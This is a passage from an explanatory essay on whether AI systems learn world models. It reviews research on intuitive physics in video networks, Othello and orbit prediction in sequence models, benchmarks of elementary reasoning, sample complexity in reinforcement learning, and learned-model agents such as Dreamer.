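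A preference for one kind of movement doesn't explain V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys, which also uses matched sets of four, because a model relying on that preference would score about 50% there. It does fit the weak results on solidity. Hristov and colleagues also looked for a single level of error above which a video could count as impossible. The level they fitted on separate scenes wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos. Infant experiments don't use a fixed cut-off either, so this is no reason to rate V-JEPA 2 below infants. But a robot watching a real cup has only one version of events to judge, and a cut-off that raised so many false alarms would be useless to it.

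### Learning from what a child sees

These networks learned from online and research videos, which differ from what an infant sees. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network would learn more from a child's view. They trained a V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

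On IntPhys 2, this network scored 0.50, exactly chance. A pixel predictor trained on the same videos scored 0.53, and a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 0.54. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours, scored 0.52, so the extra video made almost no difference on this test. Bordes and colleagues reported a higher score for V-JEPA 2, 0.575, which is another sign of how much the settings matter.

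The study cannot show that a child's visual experience contains too little information to learn physics. When every model scores near chance, the test cannot show which kind of training is better. The SAYCam videos are also short, with a combined length less than half the time a four-month-old has been awake. Recording began at six months, after the age at which infants passed the shelf experiment. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is small and has no record of the child's own movements, which may help children make sense of what they see.

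*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from similar videos, using a different design and different tests. The main network learned from 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, equal to about three months of waking life. Another version used 132 hours from a single child, or about two weeks.

The network sees one complete frame and a random 10% of the patches in another frame, taken 0.15 to 0.45 seconds later. It is trained to fill in the rest of the second frame by minimizing the squared error in the pixels. This kind of training carries the risk illustrated by the example of the overhang and the leaves, but here the few visible patches reveal most of how things moved. The network can take the appearance of things from the first frame and their movement from the patches. If one patch shows that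 a branch has swung left, for example, the network can work out where to draw the leaves around it.

The researchers query the trained network by altering its input and comparing its predictions. To find which pixels belong to a cup, for example, they move one patch of the cup slightly and look at what else moves in the predicted frame. The rest of the cup moves with the patch and the table doesn't, so they can pick out the cup's pixels without training the network on labelled cups.

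The version trained on all the children was more than 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. It found the outlines of objects about as well as some networks trained on large sets of labelled pictures. The researchers also made a test of simple physics, in which a hand moves one or two objects. The test covers whether an object moves as a whole, what happens when the hand moves the upper or lower of two stacked objects, and whether a push passes from one object to another. The network scored close to 100% in almost every category. The version trained on a single child did about as well on most tasks.

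These scores are compatible with the failures on IntPhys 2, because the tests have little in common. In the hand test, the network predicts less than half a second ahead and receives the hand's final position, so it only has to predict how the hand's movement affects the objects. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true second frame than the first frame is. The network never has to keep track of an object that is out of sight, which Aw and colleagues say would need a network with memory for more frames. When the future is uncertain, the network produces a blur, so a box at its tipping point would be a hard case. Aw and colleagues did not test one.

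The researchers also built more into the design than "trained on one child's video" suggests. They chose how much of each frame to hide, and hiding 45% of both frames instead made the network substantially worse, even though it received the same total amount of information. They also wrote the procedures that turn its predictions into outlines, depths and so on. They call this "architectural nativism", in which the learning method and the procedures for using what it learns are innate, but the knowledge is not. The procedures are short enough to fit into a genome, as evolution would require.

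A standard V-JEPA 2 trained on the same children's videos did not reach these scores on the hand test, although the version trained on far more video did. So the head-camera study by Su and colleagues may have found a limit of one training method rather than of children's visual experience. Scores on the physical test reached most of their final level after 9% of training, while scores for finding object outlines took 70%. Spelke argues that a learner must pick out objects before learning how they behave, which would suggest the opposite order. But Aw and colleagues warn that the order partly reflects how hard each test is.

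### Physical variables inside the networks

Tests of surprise and of generated video measure what a network outputs. Researchers can also look for physical information inside the network with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from the network's internal numbers. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. In the first layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes could barely distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos. Their accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output.

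The largest VideoMAEv2 model showed a similar rise, although it predicts pixels and had done poorly on the surprise test. Its poor result was therefore not simply due to a lack of information. A network can encode the difference between possible and impossible events without making larger prediction errors on the impossible ones.

In V-JEPA 2, the signals for an object's direction of motion and for physical possibility were almost independent of each other. Joseph and colleagues had to adjust dozens of dimensions together to change the direction that the network encoded. A physics simulator, by contrast, stores direction once and uses it for every calculation. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports a simpler code for possibility, with most of the signal in two or three dimensions, but its probes reached only 70.1% on IntPhys. The two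 findings are compatible because one concerns direction and the other concerns possibility. It remains unclear whether a distributed code makes planning harder, since a model doesn't have to resemble a simulator to give the right probabilities.

Probes have also produced the highest recent scores on IntPhys 2. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of probe, including one that can relate different moments of a video. They counted a set of four videos as correct only if both possible videos scored higher than both impossible ones. Random scores would meet this standard one time in six, because there are six ways to choose the top two videos. The figures below are therefore not directly comparable from row to row.

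| Source | How the answer is obtained | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAE | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordes and colleagues | Prediction error, best settings | 57.5% | 53.8% | 50% |
| Su and colleagues | Prediction error | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| Hristov and colleagues | Simple probe | 57.9% | 49.2% | 50% |
| Punzo and colleagues | Probe that relates moments, whole sets of four | 66.0% | 73.9% | 17% |

The versions of VideoMAE also differ, and the one in the second row learned from SAYCam. Even so, the result in the last row is clearly better than guessing, and the pixel predictor did better there than the latent one. The latent predictor was ahead when Hristov and colleagues used a simple probe. The ranking therefore depends on how researchers read the network, which weakens any claim that only latent prediction can capture physics. Unlike the other methods, though, probes learn from labelled examples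 of impossible events, so part of the skill may come from that extra training.

Video generators contain physical information too. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied three diffusion models, which produce a video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The researchers ran this process backwards, from a finished video to noise, and used probes along the way to separate possible from impossible videos. The probes' best average accuracy across IntPhys and InfLevel was 81%, compared with 71% for V-JEPA 2. Probes applied to the compressed video that the generators take as input did no better than chance, so the generators had built up the signal. Probes also recovered a thrown ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting speed nearly as well.

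Two of the three generators, Wan and CogVideoX, are smaller relatives of models that failed the flip test, but the probe results don't establish that those models encoded the right answer and failed to draw it. The probes worked on whole videos, in which the ball had already flown or the object had already vanished, while the flip test provides only the first frame. Recognising that an event broke the rules is easier than predicting an event from a few millimetres of overhang. Esmati and colleagues also disrupted the generators' layers one at a time, and the layers that most affected how plausible the new videos looked were not the ones where the probes worked best. Information that a probe can find may therefore have little effect on what the generator draws. To show that a generator had encoded the tipping point but not used it, someone would have to find the overhang in its internal numbers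 when it has been given only the first frame.

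## What models trained on text have learned about the world

A network trained only on text receives the word "cup" as a token, never a picture of a cup. If a network trained on pixels can still be unable to tell which boxes will fall, tokens look even less promising, because a token doesn't resemble the thing it stands for.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells his example of a system that has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. If the system looks up the word for "cup", it finds more Chinese words, and looking those up leads only to others. It could work through the whole book without learning which word refers to something people drink from.

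The search ends only if the reader already knows some of the words in another way. According to *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), this is almost certainly by being able to pick out, with the senses and the body, the things the words refer to. Once a reader knows enough words this way, definitions can supply the rest. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. Harnad's own solution, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains it, had the same structure. Categories learned through the senses would ground a basic set of symbols, and combining those would produce all the others.

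Harnad asked how symbols in a program that manipulates them by explicit rules could have meaning for the program itself, instead of a meaning that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He hoped neural networks would connect symbols to the senses, but a language model trained on text alone is a neural network that gets only symbols. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) therefore applies his objection to text as well.

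Harnad's objection is about what symbols refer to, whereas a world model has to predict correctly what happens next. A system could do this without knowing what its symbols refer to. Similarly, someone could memorise the map of an underground railway and plan any journey on it without knowing which city it belongs to, though to take a train they would also have to match the map to a real station. So even if Harnad is right about reference, a model trained on text might still have learned how the things described in the text behave.

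### What human text already contains

The main reply to the grounding objection is that human text is high-level input. A camera pointed at the box on the table also records the leaves outside the window. A person might write, "The box was sticking out over the edge, and when the door slammed it fell." The writer has already divided the scene into a box, an edge and a door, suggested a cause, and left out the leaves. The overhang takes up 0.3% of the pixels in the video frame but five of the fifteen words in the sentence, and those words help to predict the last one. Text also contains things that no camera records, such as motives. "She moved the cup because the cat was on the table" only makes sense to a reader who knows what cats do and what she wanted to prevent.

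A model trained on such sentences inherits abstractions from evolution, which gave people brains that pick out objects and agents, and from culture, which gave them words for the distinctions they found useful. This reply is a large concession to the argument, because the learner did not find the abstractions alone. It also weakens Byrnes's appeal to GPT-3, because the people who wrote its training text had done part of the work. But on this view the trained model still has the abstractions. The third premise, that learning systems start from pixels or tokens, is true of the network before training but misleading about text, because people with world models chose the order of the tokens.

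Text covers the world unevenly, however, because writers leave out what every reader knows and rarely give measurements. Someone who reads a lot will learn that overhanging things tend to fall, but will seldom read how many centimetres of a particular box stuck out. A model trained on text will therefore probably know the general rule but have trouble judging from a picture how far a box sticks out. It might also have learned only which phrases usually go together, and fluent answers alone can't rule this out.

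### A board recovered from a list of moves

To test whether a model has learned more than phrases, researchers need a world whose state they know exactly. The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows only where the players put their discs, so working out which discs are now black requires replaying all the flips.

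In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the input indicated that there was a board or which squares were neighbours. In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation alone does not explain this accuracy, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

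The researchers then trained probes, which were small neural networks, to read the board from the network's internal numbers. The probes could tell whether each square was black, white or empty with an error of 1.7%. The error was about 26% when the same kind of probe was used on an untrained network, so the accuracy depended on what the network had learned. Finally, the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe reported a change to one square, and let the network continue from there. Its predictions then differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Editing worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

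The Othello network uses its encoded board to predict moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes three levels of evidence: legal play, reading the encoded board, and editing it. The Othello network provides all three. For video generators, most of the missing evidence is at the third level, which would show that changing an encoded fact changes the predicted future.

Simpler, linear probes had failed to find the black and white discs, with errors above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe trained on those labels works. This encoding makes sense because whether a move is legal depends on whose discs surround the square, not on their colour. As with the box and the lamp,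 the network used different variables from the ones the researchers expected.

A high probe score can still be misleading if the input already gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input achieve on their own, and a ceiling, the best score the full input allows. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

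$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For Othello, Garg calculated the floor by assuming that each disc keeps the colour it had when placed. This gives the right colour 80% of the time. A linear probe for black and white scores 74%, which closes (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −30% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. It is therefore no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scores 99% against a floor of 81%, which closes more than nine-tenths of the gap, so this stricter test still supports the claim that the network tracks the board.

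The same correction helps with models trained on ordinary text. Earlier researchers had reported that Llama-2, a language model from 2023, encodes where places are on Earth. Some of this information is in the spelling of a place's name, which can indicate its language and therefore its region. Garg found that fragments of two to four letters explained 61% of the variation in position for places around the world and 46% for places in the United States. The published probes explained between 63% and 77% of the remaining variation, so the model had learned a rough map that the names alone don't contain. For places within New York City, the probes did no better than the spelling, perhaps because many entries included the name of a borough.

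Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them recovered the layout of the board, with accuracies of up to 99%. Relations among symbols can therefore reveal the structure of a world, provided that the symbols describe events in it. A list of moves records such events, whereas the dictionary in the earlier example contains only definitions. But some of Harnad's problem remains. If every square's name referred to the diagonally opposite square instead, random games would produce the same lists of moves equally often, so no number of games could show which corner of a real board is A1.

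### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network might use its model of the world only for the task it was trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained networks new tasks. They simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of positions, with every coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 tokens. A network with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, with an average squared error about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that the planet would stay where it was.

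The new task was to predict the strength of the sun's pull on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers trained the network further on examples of the force, had it predict the force elsewhere, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. On five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass, and didn't involve distance at all. When a simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

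An astronomer can predict orbits very well by fitting ellipses to them, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton, but an ellipse doesn't directly show what force is acting. By the standard of an actionable world model, the network had learned enough to predict orbits but too little for the related task of working out the force.

Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the task to three general language models of the time, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a list of 450 positions with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but didn't identify the numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so they apparently failed to recognise it in unlabelled numbers. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models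 have since replaced all three, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

The researchers repeated the exercise with Othello. They invented new tasks by giving each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on 100 examples at a time. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71. The trained network also tended to confuse different positions, especially when the same moves were legal in both. When the researchers trained another type of network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board on which exactly the right moves were legal. The merged cup model had the same fault of lumping together states that made no difference to its original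 goal.

Some of what the networks had learned did transfer. On a different new task, judging which colour had more discs, the transformer already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. The editing experiments are also compatible with these results, since they show that the network uses a board to predict moves, while the random labels show that it doesn't automatically use that board when it learns something else from a few examples.

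*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, explained why the orbit network had failed. The network represented each coordinate with one of 7,000 tokens. Before training, the tokens for two neighbouring positions are no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn from examples which positions are close. It had learned this only roughly, which made distances unreliable, and gravitational force depends on distance. Bare symbols clearly did harm here, because rounding the coordinates into tokens discarded information about closeness that was obvious in the original numbers.

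Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small mistakes would not build up. These networks predicted orbits better than the token versions, but they still learned Kepler's approach. When a network saw up to 100 past positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from it almost perfectly, but the force much less well. When the researchers limited the network to the last two positions, this reversed, and the probe recovered the force with an accuracy of 0.999 out of 1.

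The reason is that two positions are too few to fit an ellipse without using the physics, but enough to calculate the next step:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms on the right continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. Here $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration and $\Delta t$ is the time between positions. A network that is given only two positions has to compute something like $\vec a_t$ to predict accurately.

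The changes are general assumptions that nearby numbers mean nearby places and that the recent past is enough for prediction, and they include nothing about gravity. This supports the view that a learner can find a law with modest inductive biases. But the researchers chose a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. The network with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately, so training on prediction alone would have favoured the ellipse. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and a simpler set of orbits, so they have not shown that their network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

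The Othello and orbit networks are a better test of what a model can learn from predicting symbols alone, because their data contained no human descriptions of the board or of gravity. Their results are mixed. Language models had the advantage of human text, and many now learn from pictures too, so their performance has to be judged separately.

### Elementary questions in 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how well leading models answer questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model sees a row of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family was developed from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once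 in four tries, and that reviewers considered simple, relatable and shocking for a leading model to fail.

Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants, the same five averaged 86%. Much of this drop is expected from random mistakes alone, because a model that makes one 3% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. Given several tries, all five could solve every family of questions, so they did not lack the ability altogether. Weaker models were far less consistent, and the lowest score the paper highlights was 18.6%.

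Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. *StateSight* (2026), which tests whether models can reconstruct a spatial arrangement from a picture, found a similar pattern. The most common errors were misreading or wrongly reconstructing the image, followed by errors in the approach to reasoning.

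The exam only partly tests common sense about how the world works. Just 16 of its 544 questions concern basic physics, gravity and hidden objects, and another 8 concern causes and hypothetical changes. Many of the others test arithmetic, counting or following instructions exactly. This may be partly because a question was included only if at least one model got it wrong. The scores therefore show that leading models answer elementary questions well but not perfectly reliably. They can't show how complete the models' knowledge of everyday objects is.

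A wrong answer is often poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports tests of 21 models on reworded school mathematics problems. Of the problems the median model failed in their standard wording, it solved 64% in at least one other wording. It also failed at least one other wording of 18% of the problems it had solved, so a single success does not prove robust knowledge either.

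Acting on everyday knowledge is harder than answering questions about it. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test in which AI agents carry out personal tasks using emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of them out of date. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases. They could presumably have explained what a school pick-up is, but they did not recognise that it was relevant to the task.

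### Proving theorems and miscounting mugs

Kelly and colleagues contrast these mistakes with recent advances on much harder problems. Their examples include AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, in the proof checker Lean. Models can also complete long software tasks, so it seems odd that they miscount mugs.

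Part of the difference is in how the model receives the state. In a proof, the definitions and all the earlier steps are already in symbols, and a proof checker can decide whether the next step is valid. Most of what matters in a program is also written down. In this respect, mathematics and software are more like chess than like the cup. Counting the mugs requires hardly any knowledge, but the model has to extract the state from pixels. The vision-language model in the flip test was also weak at this, and did better once it could measure the image with code.

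This looks like Moravec's contrast between abstract thought and perception, but the exam can't confirm it. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that people find easy and some models got wrong, which creates the selection effect Narayanan warned about. Google has also reported recent progress on the exam, which suggests that the remaining errors are not a fixed limit.

The achievements count most against the strong conclusion that no amount of data and computing power would be enough. Larson argues for something close to it on the grounds that machine learning only detects regularities, but a proof that nobody had written before is hard to describe as a regularity in the training text. Larson could answer that a proof follows from its assumptions, while common sense requires guessing at an explanation that may be wrong. That difference is real, but models also make such guesses whenever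 they find the cause of a fault in a program. The remaining visual errors don't save the strong conclusion, because a system that answers 97% of elementary questions correctly has much of the knowledge it was supposed to be unable to acquire. The errors do matter for action, since a robot that misreads one cup in thirty will often break things.

The success of language models does little to weaken the weak conclusion, that current methods need help or far more experience than an animal gets. These models had an enormous amount of help from human text, and many were also trained with reinforcement learning. Their success doesn't prove that such help is necessary, but a learner would have to succeed without it to refute the weak conclusion. The networks trained on children's head-camera video come closer to learning without such help, but so far they have passed much narrower tests.

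## Trial-and-error learning and the size of the search

Language models got most of their knowledge from text that people wrote, a source that a system learning only by acting doesn't have. According to the fifth premise, such a system can't find a good world model in feasible time because there are too many possibilities to try.

### The combination lock

Suppose a learner has to choose one of 10 actions at each of 20 steps, and gets a reward only if all 20 choices are right. This is in effect a combination lock with

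$$10^{20}$$

possible combinations. At a million tries a second, trying them all would take 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 3 million years. Nineteen right choices earn as much as none, so each failure rules out a single sequence and gives no hint about the others.

The same lock is easy if a reward arrives after every five correct steps. The learner needs at most 10⁵ = 100,000 tries to find the first five actions. It can then repeat those and search for the next five. Four such stages take at most 400,000 tries, which is less than half a second at the same speed. (A robot that needed ten seconds for each try would take about 46 days.)

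Feedback other than reward can also break up the search. Suppose the reward still comes only at the end, but a light shows after each action whether it was the right one. A systematic learner can then return to the furthest point it has reached and try something new there. It finds each action in at most 10 tries, and so opens the whole lock in at most 200. A learner that chooses at random at every step gains nothing from the light and still succeeds, on average, only once in 10²⁰ tries. The size of the search therefore depends partly on what the learner can see and how well it explores.

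### Counting states instead of sequences

Theorists measure the difficulty of reinforcement learning by the number of states $S$, the number of actions $A$ and the horizon $H$, which is the number of steps in one try. Assume that the total reward for a try lies between 0 and 1, that the rules may differ from step to step, and that the learner wants a policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A standard result is that for every learning method there is some world in which it needs at least about

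$$c\,\frac{S A H}{\varepsilon^2}$$

tries, where $c$ is a constant.

The proof uses a world in which the learner picks a place to act, an action and a time. Every combination succeeds half the time, except one, which succeeds slightly more often. There are about $S \times A \times H$ combinations, and each try tests only one. Telling a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from a fair one takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 tosses, which is where the $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the formula gives 20 million tries, multiplied by the constant.

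The figure of twenty million grows only in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps. The 10²⁰ for the lock without a light is consistent with this, because that lock has far more states than it appears to have. The learner can use only its list of past actions, so every different list counts as a separate state. There are about 10¹⁹ lists, and multiplying by the 10 possible next actions gives 10²⁰. With the light, the learner needs to know only how far it has got, which leaves 20 states.

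### Pictures and hidden states

A learner with a camera can receive far more different pictures than there are states. An image of 65,536 pixels with 256 levels of brightness can take 256⁶⁵⁵³⁶ forms, a number with more than 157,000 digits. Almost none of these ever occur, but ordinary variation still produces many more pictures than states. If a lamp with 1,000 brightness levels flickers beside the lock, the 20 states produce 20,000 different pictures. A learner that treats each picture as a new state has to learn the same thing about each of the 20 states 1,000 times.

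The number of tries can depend on the number of hidden states instead, provided that each picture could have come from only one of them. The 20,000 pictures then fall into 20 groups, which the learner has to discover, and acting helps it do so. Roughly, two pictures belong together if the same situations and actions lead to both and the same things happen afterwards. Theorists have designed methods along these lines and proved that the number of tries grows with the number of hidden states, actions and steps, but not with the number of pictures. It also grows with the logarithm of the number of groupings the learner considers, so doubling the number of groupings adds very few tries.

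These proofs assume that the right grouping, or one close to it, is among the candidates, so a learner still needs an inductive bias, though it can be a broad one. The proofs also cover only the number of tries, not computing time, and finding the best grouping may take a lot of computation.

The condition that a picture reveals the state is more restrictive. A picture shows a box's overhang, even if the difference is only a few pixels, but it doesn't show the contents of a closed cupboard or the weight of a sealed carton. When nothing the learner sees reveals the decisive fact, the problem can become as hard as the lock without a light.

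### Why the physical world is easier than a lock

A lower bound of this kind means that every method does badly in some possible world, which need not be the one people and robots live in. Locksmiths design locks so that a nearly correct combination is useless, but the physical world is mostly regular. A push that moves a cup 3 cm will move it about as far if the hand starts a millimetre further left, and much of what works for a cup also works for a jug. Feedback also usually comes along the way. Someone who reaches for a cup and misses can see the gap and use it to correct the next attempt.

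A learner that is building a world model can also learn a lot from a failed attempt. Turing's limit on how much a pupil can learn from rewards doesn't apply to what the pupil observes. A robot that drops a cup gets a single low reward, but it also gets several seconds of video showing how a cup slips, falls and breaks. It can use the video to predict the results of actions it hasn't tried.

Long tasks remain a problem even when the world is regular. Someone who cooks a meal has to choose among many objects, tools and orders of work, and each choice multiplies the number of combinations. The roboticists Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez emphasise this combinatorial complexity. The world also has no built-in numerical score for partial success. Animals have pain, hunger and curiosity to guide them instead, and evolution produced these through a search with far more tries than any single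 animal gets, however much computation that search would take.

Knowing which actions look promising can reduce the search even more than extra rewards. Take the original lock, with no light and a reward only at the end, and suppose that the learner's first guess at each step is right half the time instead of one time in ten. The chance that all 20 guesses are right is then (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If each guess is right nine times in ten, the chance is

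$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12,$$

and the learner will typically succeed within about eight tries. Fairly unreliable knowledge can therefore turn an impossible search into an easy one.

### People without their usual knowledge

People bring a great deal of such knowledge to a new task. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on it. They built a simple computer game in which a figure has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They did not tell players the goal. They then redrew the game in several ways that removed familiar cues but mostly kept its underlying structure, and had a different group of 120 people play each version.

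| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Textures fill the empty space | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Textures fill the space and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
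| Decoy blocks surround the plain blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

Players took roughly twice as long when they couldn't use their knowledge of particular things, such as the fact that keys open doors. In the original game almost everyone took the key before going to the door, but when both were plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. General expectations mattered more, and players lost the most time when they could no longer assume that anything that stands out is worth investigating, or that things that look alike behave alike. With all the visual cues hidden, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish the game only by memorising it. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

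This game was too large for the learning programs of the time, so the researchers used a simpler one to compare people with a machine. People needed about 3,000 inputs to finish it with normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures. A curiosity-driven reinforcement-learning agent, which also earned reward for reaching situations it predicted badly, needed about 4 million inputs for either version. The unfamiliar textures didn't slow the agent because it had none of the prior knowledge that they kept people from using.

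The experiment shows how valuable prior knowledge is in a search, but not where that knowledge comes from. The players were adults and had certainly learned some of what they knew, such as what a key is for. They could have partly inherited the expectation that distinct objects matter. People kept some advantages even in the version that hid all the visual cues, because things still fell downwards and the arrow keys still worked as expected. At the rate of the simpler game, 20 minutes of play would be about 60,000 inputs, far below 4 million. This rough estimate suggests that the hidden visual cues did not account for the whole difference between people and the agent. Other knowledge or a better way of learning could explain the rest.

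### Practising inside a learned model

An agent can also reduce the number of real tries by learning a world model and practising inside it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; a version published in Nature, 2025) describes the best-known example, Dreamer. It learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft using screen images and the contents of its inventory, without recordings of human play. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools from it, use these to mine stone and iron, make an iron pickaxe and then dig deep underground. Each game takes place in a newly generated landscape, so the agent can't memorise a route.

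Dreamer consists of three networks that learn at the same time: a world model, a critic and an actor. The world model turns each observation into a compact code. It uses the codes so far and the agent's latest action to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game continues. It also learns to reconstruct the original image, so that the codes keep information about the scene. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, and the actor chooses actions.

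The actor and critic learn only from imagined experience. Starting from a situation that the agent really met, the world model and the actor generate an imagined sequence of 16 steps. Oh calls such a sequence a rollout, to distinguish it from a trajectory of real events. Sixteen steps are less than a second of play, which is far too short to reach a diamond, so the critic has to estimate what comes afterwards. In simplified form, its estimate $v$ should satisfy

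$$v(s_t) \approx r_t + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}).$$

A situation's value is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the next situation. When the agent first obtains iron, the situation just before that gains value, then the one before it, and so on. Dreamer uses a discount factor of 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its full value. The actor also gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, which makes it explore.

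Because the model has to redraw the image, it could use too much of its capacity on leaves and miss an overhang. Hafner and colleagues recognise that many details in three-dimensional scenes don't matter for control, while a single pixel can matter in some simple games. Part of their solution is to push the codes weakly towards being predictable, and only until they are predictable enough. The codes are also trained to predict rewards, so a detail that affects the reward is more likely to be kept even if it covers few pixels. With the same settings, Dreamer did better than specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, though each task or group of tasks needed its own training. Larger versions needed less experience to solve a task, so the number of tries depends on the model's size even when the method stays the same.

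The Minecraft agents trained for 100 million steps each, which is about 58 days of uninterrupted play at the game's rate of 20 steps a second. To help them, the researchers rewarded progress toward the diamond. An agent earned 1 point the first time in each game that it obtained each of twelve items, beginning with a log and ending with the diamond. The researchers also made blocks break faster than in ordinary play, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random has trouble holding a button down for long.

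The twelve rewards guided Dreamer step by step, as the staged rewards do in the lock, so its success doesn't show that an agent could find diamonds by searching blindly for one distant reward. The rewards alone were not enough, though. Other methods trained on the task got as far as the iron pickaxe, but only Dreamer found diamonds, and it did so reliably.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that a later version, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds in Minecraft without any earlier interaction with the real game. It learned a model of the game from recorded play and practised inside that model. It used a hundredth of the data of an earlier agent that also learned from recordings. The recordings replaced most of the trial and error with the results of other players' searches, since those players had already found the diamonds, or at least the tools.

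### Success on a task without a general model

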